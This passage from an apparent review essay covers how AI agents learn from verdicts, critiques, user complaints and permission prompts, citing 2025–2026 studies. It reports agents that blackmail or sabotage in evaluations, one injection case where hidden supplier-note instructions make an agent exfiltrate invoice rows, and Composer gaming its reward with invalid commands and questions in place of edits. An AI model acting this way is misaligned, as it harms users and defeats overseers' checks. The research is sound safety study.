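| What the model learned from | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
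|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

With one attempt, the model that learned only from wrong answers did almost as well as the one that learned from both right and wrong answers. With 256 attempts, it did better, because it still tried various methods. The model that learned only from right answers kept repeating the methods that had worked and lost some of the others. The AIME results for 256 attempts are less reliable because the contest has only 30 problems, so a single problem changes the score by 3.3 points.

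A calculation by Zhu and colleagues shows how penalties can improve a model without any example of a right answer. At each step, the model scores every possible next token, and a higher score means a higher probability. If the model chose a token that had probability π and its answer was wrong, training lowers that token's score in proportion to π(1 − π). Training also raises the score of every other token v in proportion to π_v · π, where π_v is the probability of v.

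Suppose a server agent has a 60% chance of choosing "delete" as its next word, a 30% chance of choosing "compress" and a 10% chance of choosing "move". If it chooses "delete" and the overseer refuses, training lowers the score for "delete" by 0.24 units and raises the scores for "compress" by 0.18 and "move" by 0.06. Most of the increase goes to "compress", which was already the agent's second most likely choice. An option with a one-in-a-million chance would gain almost nothing, even if it was the one the overseer wanted. Zhu and colleagues conclude that this training refines what a model already knows and does not introduce entirely new behaviours.

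By the same formula, a penalty hardly affects a choice to which the model assigns a very high probability. At 99%, the score falls by about 0.01 units instead of 0.24. Zhu and colleagues consider this an advantage, since wrong answers also contain correct grammar and arithmetic that the model should keep. But it also means that an overseer's penalties would be slow to change a bad habit that the model follows with high probability.

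A second model, Qwen3-4B, provided a clearer test of whether penalties bring out existing abilities. Zhu and colleagues trained it with its "thinking" mode switched off. With that mode on, it gets 94.5% on MATH with one attempt. Learning only from mistakes brought it to 94.0% with the mode off, while learning only from right answers gave no improvement.

This training took far more refusals than a person could give. Each step used 8,192 attempts. If the first model failed as often in training as on the test, about 3,000 of the attempts in the first step were wrong.

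Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, trained models on multiple-choice questions and found that plausible wrong answers had more influence than implausible ones. During one critical phase of training, a model that also learned from wrong answers improved much more per example than one that saw only right answers. Training on right answers alone did little to make the plausible mistakes less likely. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) criticizes existing methods for treating a trivial formatting mistake the same as a deeply flawed argument, and proposes generating wrong answers that look almost right. An overseer's refusal of a nearly acceptable plan therefore probably teaches an agent more than a refusal of an absurd one.

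### Critiques of failed solutions

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, compared a bare verdict with a full critique. They used a Qwen2.5-7B model that had stopped improving under reinforcement learning and still failed all four attempts at 29% of its training questions. They gave the model its failed solutions to those questions, added one of three comments, and asked it to try again.

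The researchers then built the comments into a training method called Critique-GRPO. When every first attempt at a question fails, the model reads a comment and tries again. Training then uses verdicts on the first and second attempts. The trained model then takes eight tests in mathematics, science and general knowledge without comments.

| Comment on a failed solution | Stuck questions then solved, Qwen2.5-7B | Average test score after training, Qwen2.5-7B | Average test score after training, Qwen3-8B |
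|---|---|---|---|
| None (best verdict-only method) | Not tested | 42.7 | 64.5 |
| "Incorrect" | 7.1% | 44.6 | 66.0 |
| "Incorrect", plus the right final answer | 6.9% | 45.3 | 66.3 |
| Step-by-step critique | 55.4% | 47.1 | 68.3 |

With critiques, the model solved almost eight times as many of the questions it had been stuck on as it did when told only "incorrect", even though only about 60% of the critiques were valid. Adding the right final answer made no difference, perhaps because it didn't show which step was wrong.

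After training, the gap between a bare "incorrect" and a critique was only about 2 points. A critique can fix one solution without teaching a method that works on other problems, and in the tests the model had to solve new questions without help. It had also received comments only on questions where all its first attempts had failed.

The critiques also account for only part of the improvement over ordinary GRPO. Zhang and colleagues made their changes to the method one at a time with Qwen2.5-7B. Removing a penalty for moving away from the starting model added 1.5 points. Including critiques and second attempts added 0.6, selecting better second attempts added 0.7, and giving more weight to unusual steps in correct second attempts added 3.1. That last change applied to solutions the critiques had helped produce, so the critiques probably contributed more than 0.6 points.

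The critic may also know things that the model doesn't, so its critiques could provide new knowledge as well as feedback. That doesn't seem to explain the result for Qwen3-8B, because its average when it critiqued its own attempts was 68.1, almost the same as with critiques from another model.

### Turning an error message into a correction

In the first step of the Critique-GRPO experiment, the model read a critique and wrote a new solution. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use feedback to work out which parts of the original solution to change. After a failed attempt, the same model reads the feedback and recalculates how likely it would have been to write each token. Each token then gets its own advantage:

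Adv = log [ p(token | question, feedback, text so far) / p(token | question, text so far) ].

In one example, the model had to write a program that listed the numbers up to n. Its program included n, and the feedback was "Don't include n". When the model was given this feedback, it assigned a lower probability to the part of the line that set the end of the list, while the probabilities of most of the rest hardly changed. Training then moved the model's predictions without the feedback towards its predictions with it. If the probability of a wrong token fell from 80% to 10%, for example, its advantage would be −3 in base-2 logarithms, while a token whose probability stayed the same would have an advantage of zero. Ordinary GRPO would have penalised every token in the program equally.

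Hübotter and colleagues compared self-distillation with GRPO on 131 programming-contest problems, using Qwen3-8B. The feedback included error messages and failed test cases. The model solved 27.9% of the problems before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after self-distillation. Self-distillation reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts.

They then varied the feedback in shorter runs. Accuracy reached 39.9% with error messages alone and 42.6% with only a correct solution that the model had found in another attempt at the same problem. It was highest, at 48.3%, when the model received both, which together are something like an explanation and a demonstration.

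Part of the improvement came from identifying which tokens were wrong. When the researchers averaged the advantages over the whole program, accuracy fell but remained higher than with GRPO. The feedback text was therefore useful even when the method couldn't single out particular tokens.

Self-distillation can also help when the only feedback is a verdict. In science questions and tool-use tasks with no written feedback, the method compared failed attempts with successful ones and averaged 70.2%, while GRPO averaged 66.6%. Each verdict still provided at most one bit, so the advantage must have come from making better use of the verdicts.

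Written feedback is most valuable when the model always fails, because identical verdicts provide no information. Hübotter and colleagues selected problems that the original model had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts. By learning from error messages as it went, the model found solutions in about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling.

The learner has to be able to understand the feedback. Self-distillation clearly beat GRPO with the larger Qwen3 models and only slightly beat it with the smallest, but it did worse than GRPO with the weaker Qwen2.5-1.5B. Even the largest of these models are very small by 2026 standards, and the trend suggests that stronger models could learn more from explanations.

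### Learning from a user's complaints

Users usually respond to an agent by thanking it, repeating the request or complaining, and rarely give a clear verdict or a finished critique. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extracts two training signals, a verdict and a hint, from whatever follows an agent's response. A judge model reads the user's next message and votes several times on whether the response was good (+1), bad (−1) or neither (0), and the majority vote becomes the verdict. If the message also contains a useful correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the judge turns it into a short hint.

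The agent learns from the hint in much the same way as in self-distillation, by rescoring its own response with the hint in view. The hybrid method adds the two training objectives for each token:

L = w₁ · L(verdict) + w₂ · L(hint).

Both weights are 1 by default. The verdict term applies one number to the whole response, while the hint term can make some tokens more likely and others less likely. When the user's message contains no useful correction, only the verdict term remains.

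Wang and colleagues tested this with a language model playing three users. A student didn't want homework to look AI-generated, which meant no bold text or numbered lists. A teaching assistant wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens. A teacher wanted friendly comments with phrases like "well done!" None stated the preference in the first message of a session. The table gives the average number of sessions before the agent's first response satisfied the user three sessions in a row, so lower is better. "Notes" refers to Mem0, which stores written memories without changing the model.

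| Training | User | Both signals | Verdicts only | Hints only | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent for all users | Student | 11.6 | 15.4 | 30.8 | 13.6 |
| | Teaching assistant | 8.2 | 12.0 | 34.0 | 15.8 |
| | Teacher | 11.4 | 14.8 | 24.4 | 14.2 |
| | Average | 10.3 | 14.1 | 29.7 | 14.5 |
| Separate agent for each user | Student | 19.2 | 22.8 | 34.6 | 13.4 |
| | Teaching assistant | 11.8 | 22.4 | 36.0 | 16.0 |
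| | Teacher | 14.0 | 18.0 | 17.6 | 15.8 |
| | Average | 15.0 | 21.1 | 29.4 | 15.1 |

Adding hints to verdicts saved four to six sessions on average. Learning from hints alone took far longer than learning from verdicts alone in almost every case. A hint contains more information than a verdict, but every scored response gets a verdict, while only some replies contain a usable hint.

The hybrid method also depends on choosing good hints. The judge can write several, and the method selects the one that changes the model's likely tokens least. With a larger model, this took 12.5 sessions on average, compared with 16.1 when hints were chosen at random and 15.8 with verdicts alone.

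When each user had a separate agent, written notes did as well as the hybrid method and clearly better than training on verdicts. Writing explanations down where the agent will read them next time may be enough for one person's stable preferences, though the notes take up space in every later conversation.

The verdicts in this experiment contained more information than vetoes, since they included approvals and the judge had read the user's words. The preferences were also simple, and the simulated users applied them consistently. Real people might complain about several things at once or change their minds.

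### Teaching reasons instead of examples

Most of the results above concern tasks whose answers a program can check. An agent's understanding of what its overseer values can't be checked that way. The experiments with simulated users came closer to testing that understanding, but they reduced the users' preferences to rules about length, formatting and tone.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, measured how giving a model reasons affects its behavior. In their tests, an AI agent has a goal and an opportunity to achieve it unethically, by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 acted unethically in 22% of cases. After the researchers trained it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations, the rate fell only to 15%.

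They then generated new responses with instructions that encouraged the assistant to discuss its ethics and values, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant still resisted temptation in every example, but it often explained why. Training on the best set of these responses cut the rate to about 3%. The result was similar when every dataset contained 8,000 examples, so it didn't depend on the amount of data.

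In the most efficient dataset, users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas and the assistant answered carefully; the AI itself never faced temptation. Claude Sonnet 4 did as well with 3 million tokens of this advice as with 85 million tokens of examples in which an AI resisted temptation and explained why, which had brought the rate down to about 1%. It also did better on a broader test of misbehaviour, which suggests it learned something more general than how to recognise a trap.

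These comparisons don't completely isolate the effect of reasons. For the advice dataset, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles more closely, and without that step the rate was 19%. The rewriting could have improved other aspects of the advice as well as the reasons. Kutasov and colleagues also compared demonstrations with and without reasons, rather than comparing vetoes to explanations. They mention similar effects from using the same prompts in reinforcement learning, but give no figures for verdicts alone.

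In January 2026, Anthropic published a new version of Claude's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should think and behave. The old version was a list of standalone principles. Anthropic said it changed its approach because models need to understand why it wants certain behaviour if they are to use good judgment in new situations. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes a choice between giving a model clear rules and cultivating its judgment. It acknowledges that rules can make a model's behaviour more predictable, and it keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases.

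Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behaved well. This reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although neither the documents nor the stories showed how to respond in the test. The researchers conclude that combining teaching of principles with demonstrations of good behaviour seems to work best.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found almost no benefit from reasons in a different kind of test. They trained the open model gpt-oss-20b on three constitutions with the same five rules. One rule was to favour American companies, and the other four included being honest and avoiding harm. The first constitution gave no reasons, and the second gave as its reason that the constitution assigned the rules. The third presented the other four rules as serving America's interests, for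 example on the grounds that America's lead in AI depended on the world trusting American AI.

The models learned these justifications. When the researchers asked about a choice, the model with assigned rules cited its constitution and the one with value-based rules cited American outcomes. Khursheed and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for answering harmful requests posed as mathematics problems. All three models became about equally harmful and argued in similar ways that their rule against harm did not apply. No constitution did consistently better on the other tests of misalignment and capability either.

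Each constitution had only one training run, on a single model, and "be honest because it helps America" may be a weak reason. Khursheed and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from Li and colleagues, who found that explaining the values behind rules made models less likely to reinterpret the rules to excuse breaking them.

The two main experiments also tested different effects of giving reasons. Kutasov and colleagues showed the model many examples of someone reasoning through a difficult case, then tested it on new cases. Khursheed and colleagues attached a short justification to each rule, then rewarded the model for breaking one of the rules. An explanation may help an agent apply a rule to situations its overseer never mentioned, yet do little to keep the agent following the rule when later training rewards breaking it.

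## Approvals and refusals in deployed agents

In its manual mode, the coding agent Claude Code asks the user for permission before it runs a command or edits a file. People who approve or refuse requests like these have real work to protect, but their replies alone don't show whether an approval was considered or hasty.

### Approving commands and rejecting plans

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a figure of 97%. The posts may not have counted the same prompts, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that users became less careful. Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents for approval.

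| Reply | Share refused | Most bits per reply | Fewest replies for 20 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt, March figure | 7% | 0.37 | 55 |
| Permission prompt, August figure | 3% | 0.19 | 103 |
| Plan | 39% | 0.96 | 21 |

A verdict on a plan can therefore carry five times as much information as a reply to a prompt at the August rate. It is also harder to interpret, because the user could be objecting to any step in the plan.

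However, careless replies also count as information in these ceilings. A user who refused 3% of prompts at random would have the same 0.19-bit ceiling but teach the agent nothing.

The 3% also covers only the decisions that users still make. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule allowing some shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes users who accept that risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

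### One dangerous command

For the August post, Anthropic tested how carefully people read permission prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, a model that approves or blocks actions in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers refused six commands that the classifier allowed, and neither stopped the other 110.

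Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands planted early in a session, but only about 5% of those planted after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw one planted command, so the two rates come from different people. The difference still fits older research on security warnings, which *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites as showing that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it.

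Such replies reveal little about danger. Suppose, for example, that 1% of commands are dangerous, people refuse 3% of the safe ones, and the classifier blocks 0.4% of the safe ones, the rate Anthropic measured in March on its employees' real work. Learning whether a command is dangerous then provides 0.081 bits of information, the binary entropy h(0.01).

| Reviewer | Dangerous commands caught | Chance that a refused command is dangerous | Chance that an approved command is dangerous | Bits about danger per reply |
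|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers, overall | 13.6% | 4.4% | 0.89% | 0.0015 |
| Testers after 50 prompts | 5% | 1.7% | 0.98% | 0.00008 |
| Classifier | 89% | 69% | 0.11% | 0.057 |
| Flawless reviewer | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.081 |

The average tester's reply has an entropy of about 0.2 bits but carries less than 2% of the available information about danger. An approval lowers the chance of danger only from 1% to 0.89%. A refusal is also a weak warning, because about 22 of every 23 refused commands are safe. Refusals of safe commands may still show that the user wants something else, such as a different tool or a smaller change.

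The tester study has limits. Anthropic was comparing its own product with the prompts it was about to replace. The testers worked in a test environment with no files of their own to lose, and they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. Anthropic did not publish how often the testers refused safe commands, so the 3% in the illustration comes from ordinary users.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. A model classified 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The difference is in the same direction as in the tester study, but users had chosen their own mode, and the two groups may have been doing different work.

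### Prompts that show more

People can't catch a problem that the prompt doesn't show. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line, the format that gives the user the least information.

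Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured the effect of better approval prompts. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Malicious instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and it then asks for approval to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both allowed, so an approval prompt that shows only this last step looks harmless.

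Eighty volunteers each judged six safe and six unsafe requests, using one of four kinds of prompt. The last two columns of the table, calculated from their answers, show how much information each reply gives about whether the request was safe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time | Bits per reply | Bits per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 0.13 | 0.49 |
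| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| The user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| The same facts, organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 0.30 | 0.54 |

The best prompt took twice as long as the simplest one and produced slightly more than twice as much information, so the rate per minute hardly changed. An agent that only had to learn could do about as well with quick verdicts as with half as many careful ones. But careful verdicts were better for preventing harm, because they let through less than half as many unsafe requests.

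Each kind of prompt had only 20 participants, and the difference in unsafe approvals between the last two rows could be due to chance. With each of those two prompts, people approved 7 of the 30 requests in which the violation depended on a chain of several steps.

Even with the simplest prompt, the volunteers caught 45% of unsafe requests, compared with 13.6% for Anthropic's testers. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, likewise found that people who judged every action refused about 60% of those that went beyond the task. In the volunteers' experiment and in Yan's, more than a third of the actions were bad, and nobody judged more than 18 actions. People probably look harder when bad requests are common and the session is short. Deployed agents produce long runs of harmless prompts, so the testers' rate may be closer to what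 happens in practice.

### Predicting the next decision

An agent that could predict its user's replies could skip most of the prompts. Researchers tried this on smartphones long before coding agents existed. In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017) asked 131 Android users, at most once a day, whether they would have allowed an app's latest request for data. The users said they would have refused 60% of the requests.

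Android at the time asked users once for each app and type of data, then reused the answer. This matched about 84% of a typical user's later answers. A model that also learned from other users and from the circumstances of each request reached 96.8% after 12 prompts.

Most of the easy predictions came from people who hardly varied their answers. Wijesekera and colleagues classed 53% of the users as "Defaulters", who refused either less than 10% or more than 90% of requests. Reusing a user's first answer was right 93% of the time for Defaulters but only 64% of the time for everyone else, because the other users' answers depended on the situation, such as whether they could see that the app was running.

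In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked about 200 people to read descriptions of imaginary tasks and decide whether an AI assistant could share particular data, such as a passport number with a travel tool. A language model then predicted each person's decisions from their earlier decisions, their questionnaire answers and the choices of similar people.

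| Predictor | Share of decisions predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Always guessing "allow" | 69% |
| Model with no earlier decisions from the person | 66.9% |
| Model with decisions on one to four tasks | 77.7% |
| Model with the full record, 4 to 16 tasks | 85.1% |
| The same model, on the 26% of decisions it was most confident about | 94.4% |

Without a record of the person's decisions, the model did slightly worse than a program that always guessed "allow". Giving it decisions on a few tasks raised its score by almost 11 points, so people's choices follow patterns that a model can pick up quickly. But it was weakest on payment details, where mistakes matter most. It predicted 59% of those decisions correctly, compared with all of those about hobbies. The test also left out every case in which the person had asked the assistant to check again next time, and these were probably some of the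 hardest to predict.

A program can predict a user's decisions accurately without knowing anything about the user if nearly all of those decisions are the same. For Claude Code's prompts, a program that always predicted "approve" would be right about 97% of the time.

A model that perfectly predicted people's decisions would copy their mistakes. If it matched Anthropic's testers, it would approve 86% of the dangerous commands. People in Wu and colleagues' study often shared data the task didn't need, especially when they wrongly believed it did, and a model trained to match them would learn to do the same. The decisions also don't show which of two approved actions a person would have preferred.

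A past approval may not cover the next case either. Anthropic tested an early version of its classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, it might have treated the user's approval of a similar action earlier in the session as consent.

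### Training on what users accept

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, uses its users' decisions to train its models. The editor's Tab feature suggests the next change to the code, and the user can accept it by pressing a key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the training with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for making no suggestion. If a suggestion has a probability p of being accepted, its expected reward is

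0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model gains by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The real reward is more complicated and also takes account of the size of the suggestion.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). These figures suggest that the model mainly learned when not to make a suggestion. That is useful in an editor, where bad suggestions are distracting, but it isn't evidence that the model learned to write code people liked better. The training also took a great deal of feedback, as Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day.

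Cursor later applied the method to its coding agent, Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that users kept the agent's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages. They describe the training signal as noisy and say that progress requires large batches of data.

Composer also found ways to avoid negative feedback without doing better work. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the agent had issued an invalid command. The agent learned to issue invalid commands when it was likely to fail at a task, so that the failure wouldn't count. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. In another case, the agent learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. The share of replies with edits would have kept falling if Cursor hadn't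 noticed and changed the reward. An agent that learns only from vetoes has the same incentive to propose less.

### Users already explain themselves

Users of coding agents often object in words. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to share them. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and objected in messages after 45.7%, often by correcting the agent or reporting a failure. A language model sorted the messages into these categories, so the rates may be inexact, and they may not hold for other users because the developers were early adopters.

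An agent that learned only from interruptions would get at most 0.26 bits per turn and would ignore most of what its users told it. Knowing only whether the user pushed back would give it up to 0.99 bits, not counting the content of the message.

In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) tested how well such records can be used to predict a user's reply to an agent that behaves differently. From each of 89 recorded sessions, a language model extracted what the user wanted, what would satisfy them and what led them to make each request. A simulated user then used this information to reply to new agents. The method couldn't work with veto records, because they contain no criteria or reasons.

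Another model compared the simulated replies with the real ones and rated their similarity at 53 out of 100 on average. The score fell to 45 when the simulated user had to write three replies in a row. To test new behaviour, Kim and colleagues ran one agent that avoided the actions the real user had objected to and another that repeated them. The careful agent did better 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. In about half of the runs, the simulated user asked for work that the real user had never requested. A full record of what somebody said in one session therefore helps predict what they would say in another, but only roughly.

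### Reasons, rules, plans and escalation

Developers have already added several kinds of feedback to the bare veto that take little effort to give. When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar reviewer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustration from use inside OpenAI. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside a restricted area and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

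Neither company has published a comparison with refusals that gave no reason, so it isn't clear how much the reasons helped. The reasons also come from a model applying a written policy, so the agent learns more from them about that policy than about its user.

A person could also give reasons with little effort, because only refusals need them. Suppose a user refuses 3% of prompts and picks one of 20 equally likely reasons each time. Each reason adds log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits, which raises the ceiling from 0.19 to 0.32 bits per prompt. If giving a reason took 20 seconds, it would add an average of 0.6 seconds per prompt. This advantage disappears if users start approving prompts to avoid giving a reason.

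Standing rules take even less effort per decision, since one rule can settle hundreds of later cases. In Codex, users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session. But people tend to write rules that are too broad. Anthropic found that 5% of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad, such as allowing any command that runs Python. OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends narrow rules for specific commands, and when a user overrides a refusal, the approval covers only one retry of that exact action.

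Yan's experiment shows the opposite problem. Its 113 participants, who had no software background, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group judged every action. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, such as spending money and deleting things. This second group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, which left most decisions for later.

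The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11 per person, but the total time, including writing the rules, was not reliably shorter. The group with rules also blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unrequested behaviour. Most of this difference came from their answers to prompts. They approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that judged everything. The firm rules did better, blocking 31 unrequested actions and letting 15 through. Yan added participants to the group with rules after the initial random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

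Reviewing a whole plan replaces many small decisions with one. In the earlier example with 10,000 possible plans, almost every plan was wrong, so the verdict on a complete plan was predictable and the agent learned almost nothing from it. Claude Code's users accept 61% of plans, so their verdicts are much less predictable. A plan also lets the user see how the steps combine, which a series of separate prompts can hide. But the agent may depart from the plan, and a user who approves "clean up the test folders" hasn't seen the command that will do it.

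Escalation reserves the user's attention for cases that the automatic reviewer can't settle. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

The table compares the four additions with a bare veto. The bits are ceilings, and the figures for reasons use the assumptions above.

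| Feedback | Most bits from the user | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Bare veto, 3% refusals | 0.19 per prompt | A few seconds per prompt |
| Veto with one of 20 reasons | 0.32 per prompt | 0.6 seconds more per prompt on average |
| Standing rule, with the choices in Yan's experiment | 0.87 per rule | Paid once, but "ask" rules bring the prompts back |
| Verdict on a plan, 39% refusals | 0.96 per plan | Reading the whole plan |
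| Escalation | 1 per case that reaches the user | 3 cases instead of 720 prompts in OpenAI's illustration |

Escalation saves the most time, but it removes most of the user's feedback. If a user had answered all 720 prompts and refused 3% of them, the replies could have carried up to 140 bits of information, while three yes-or-no answers can carry at most 3. The real loss is probably smaller, because much of the 140 bits would have come from careless clicking. Still, an agent that rarely hears from its user has to learn their local preferences in some other way. This will affect more people as automatic review spreads. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code in August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.
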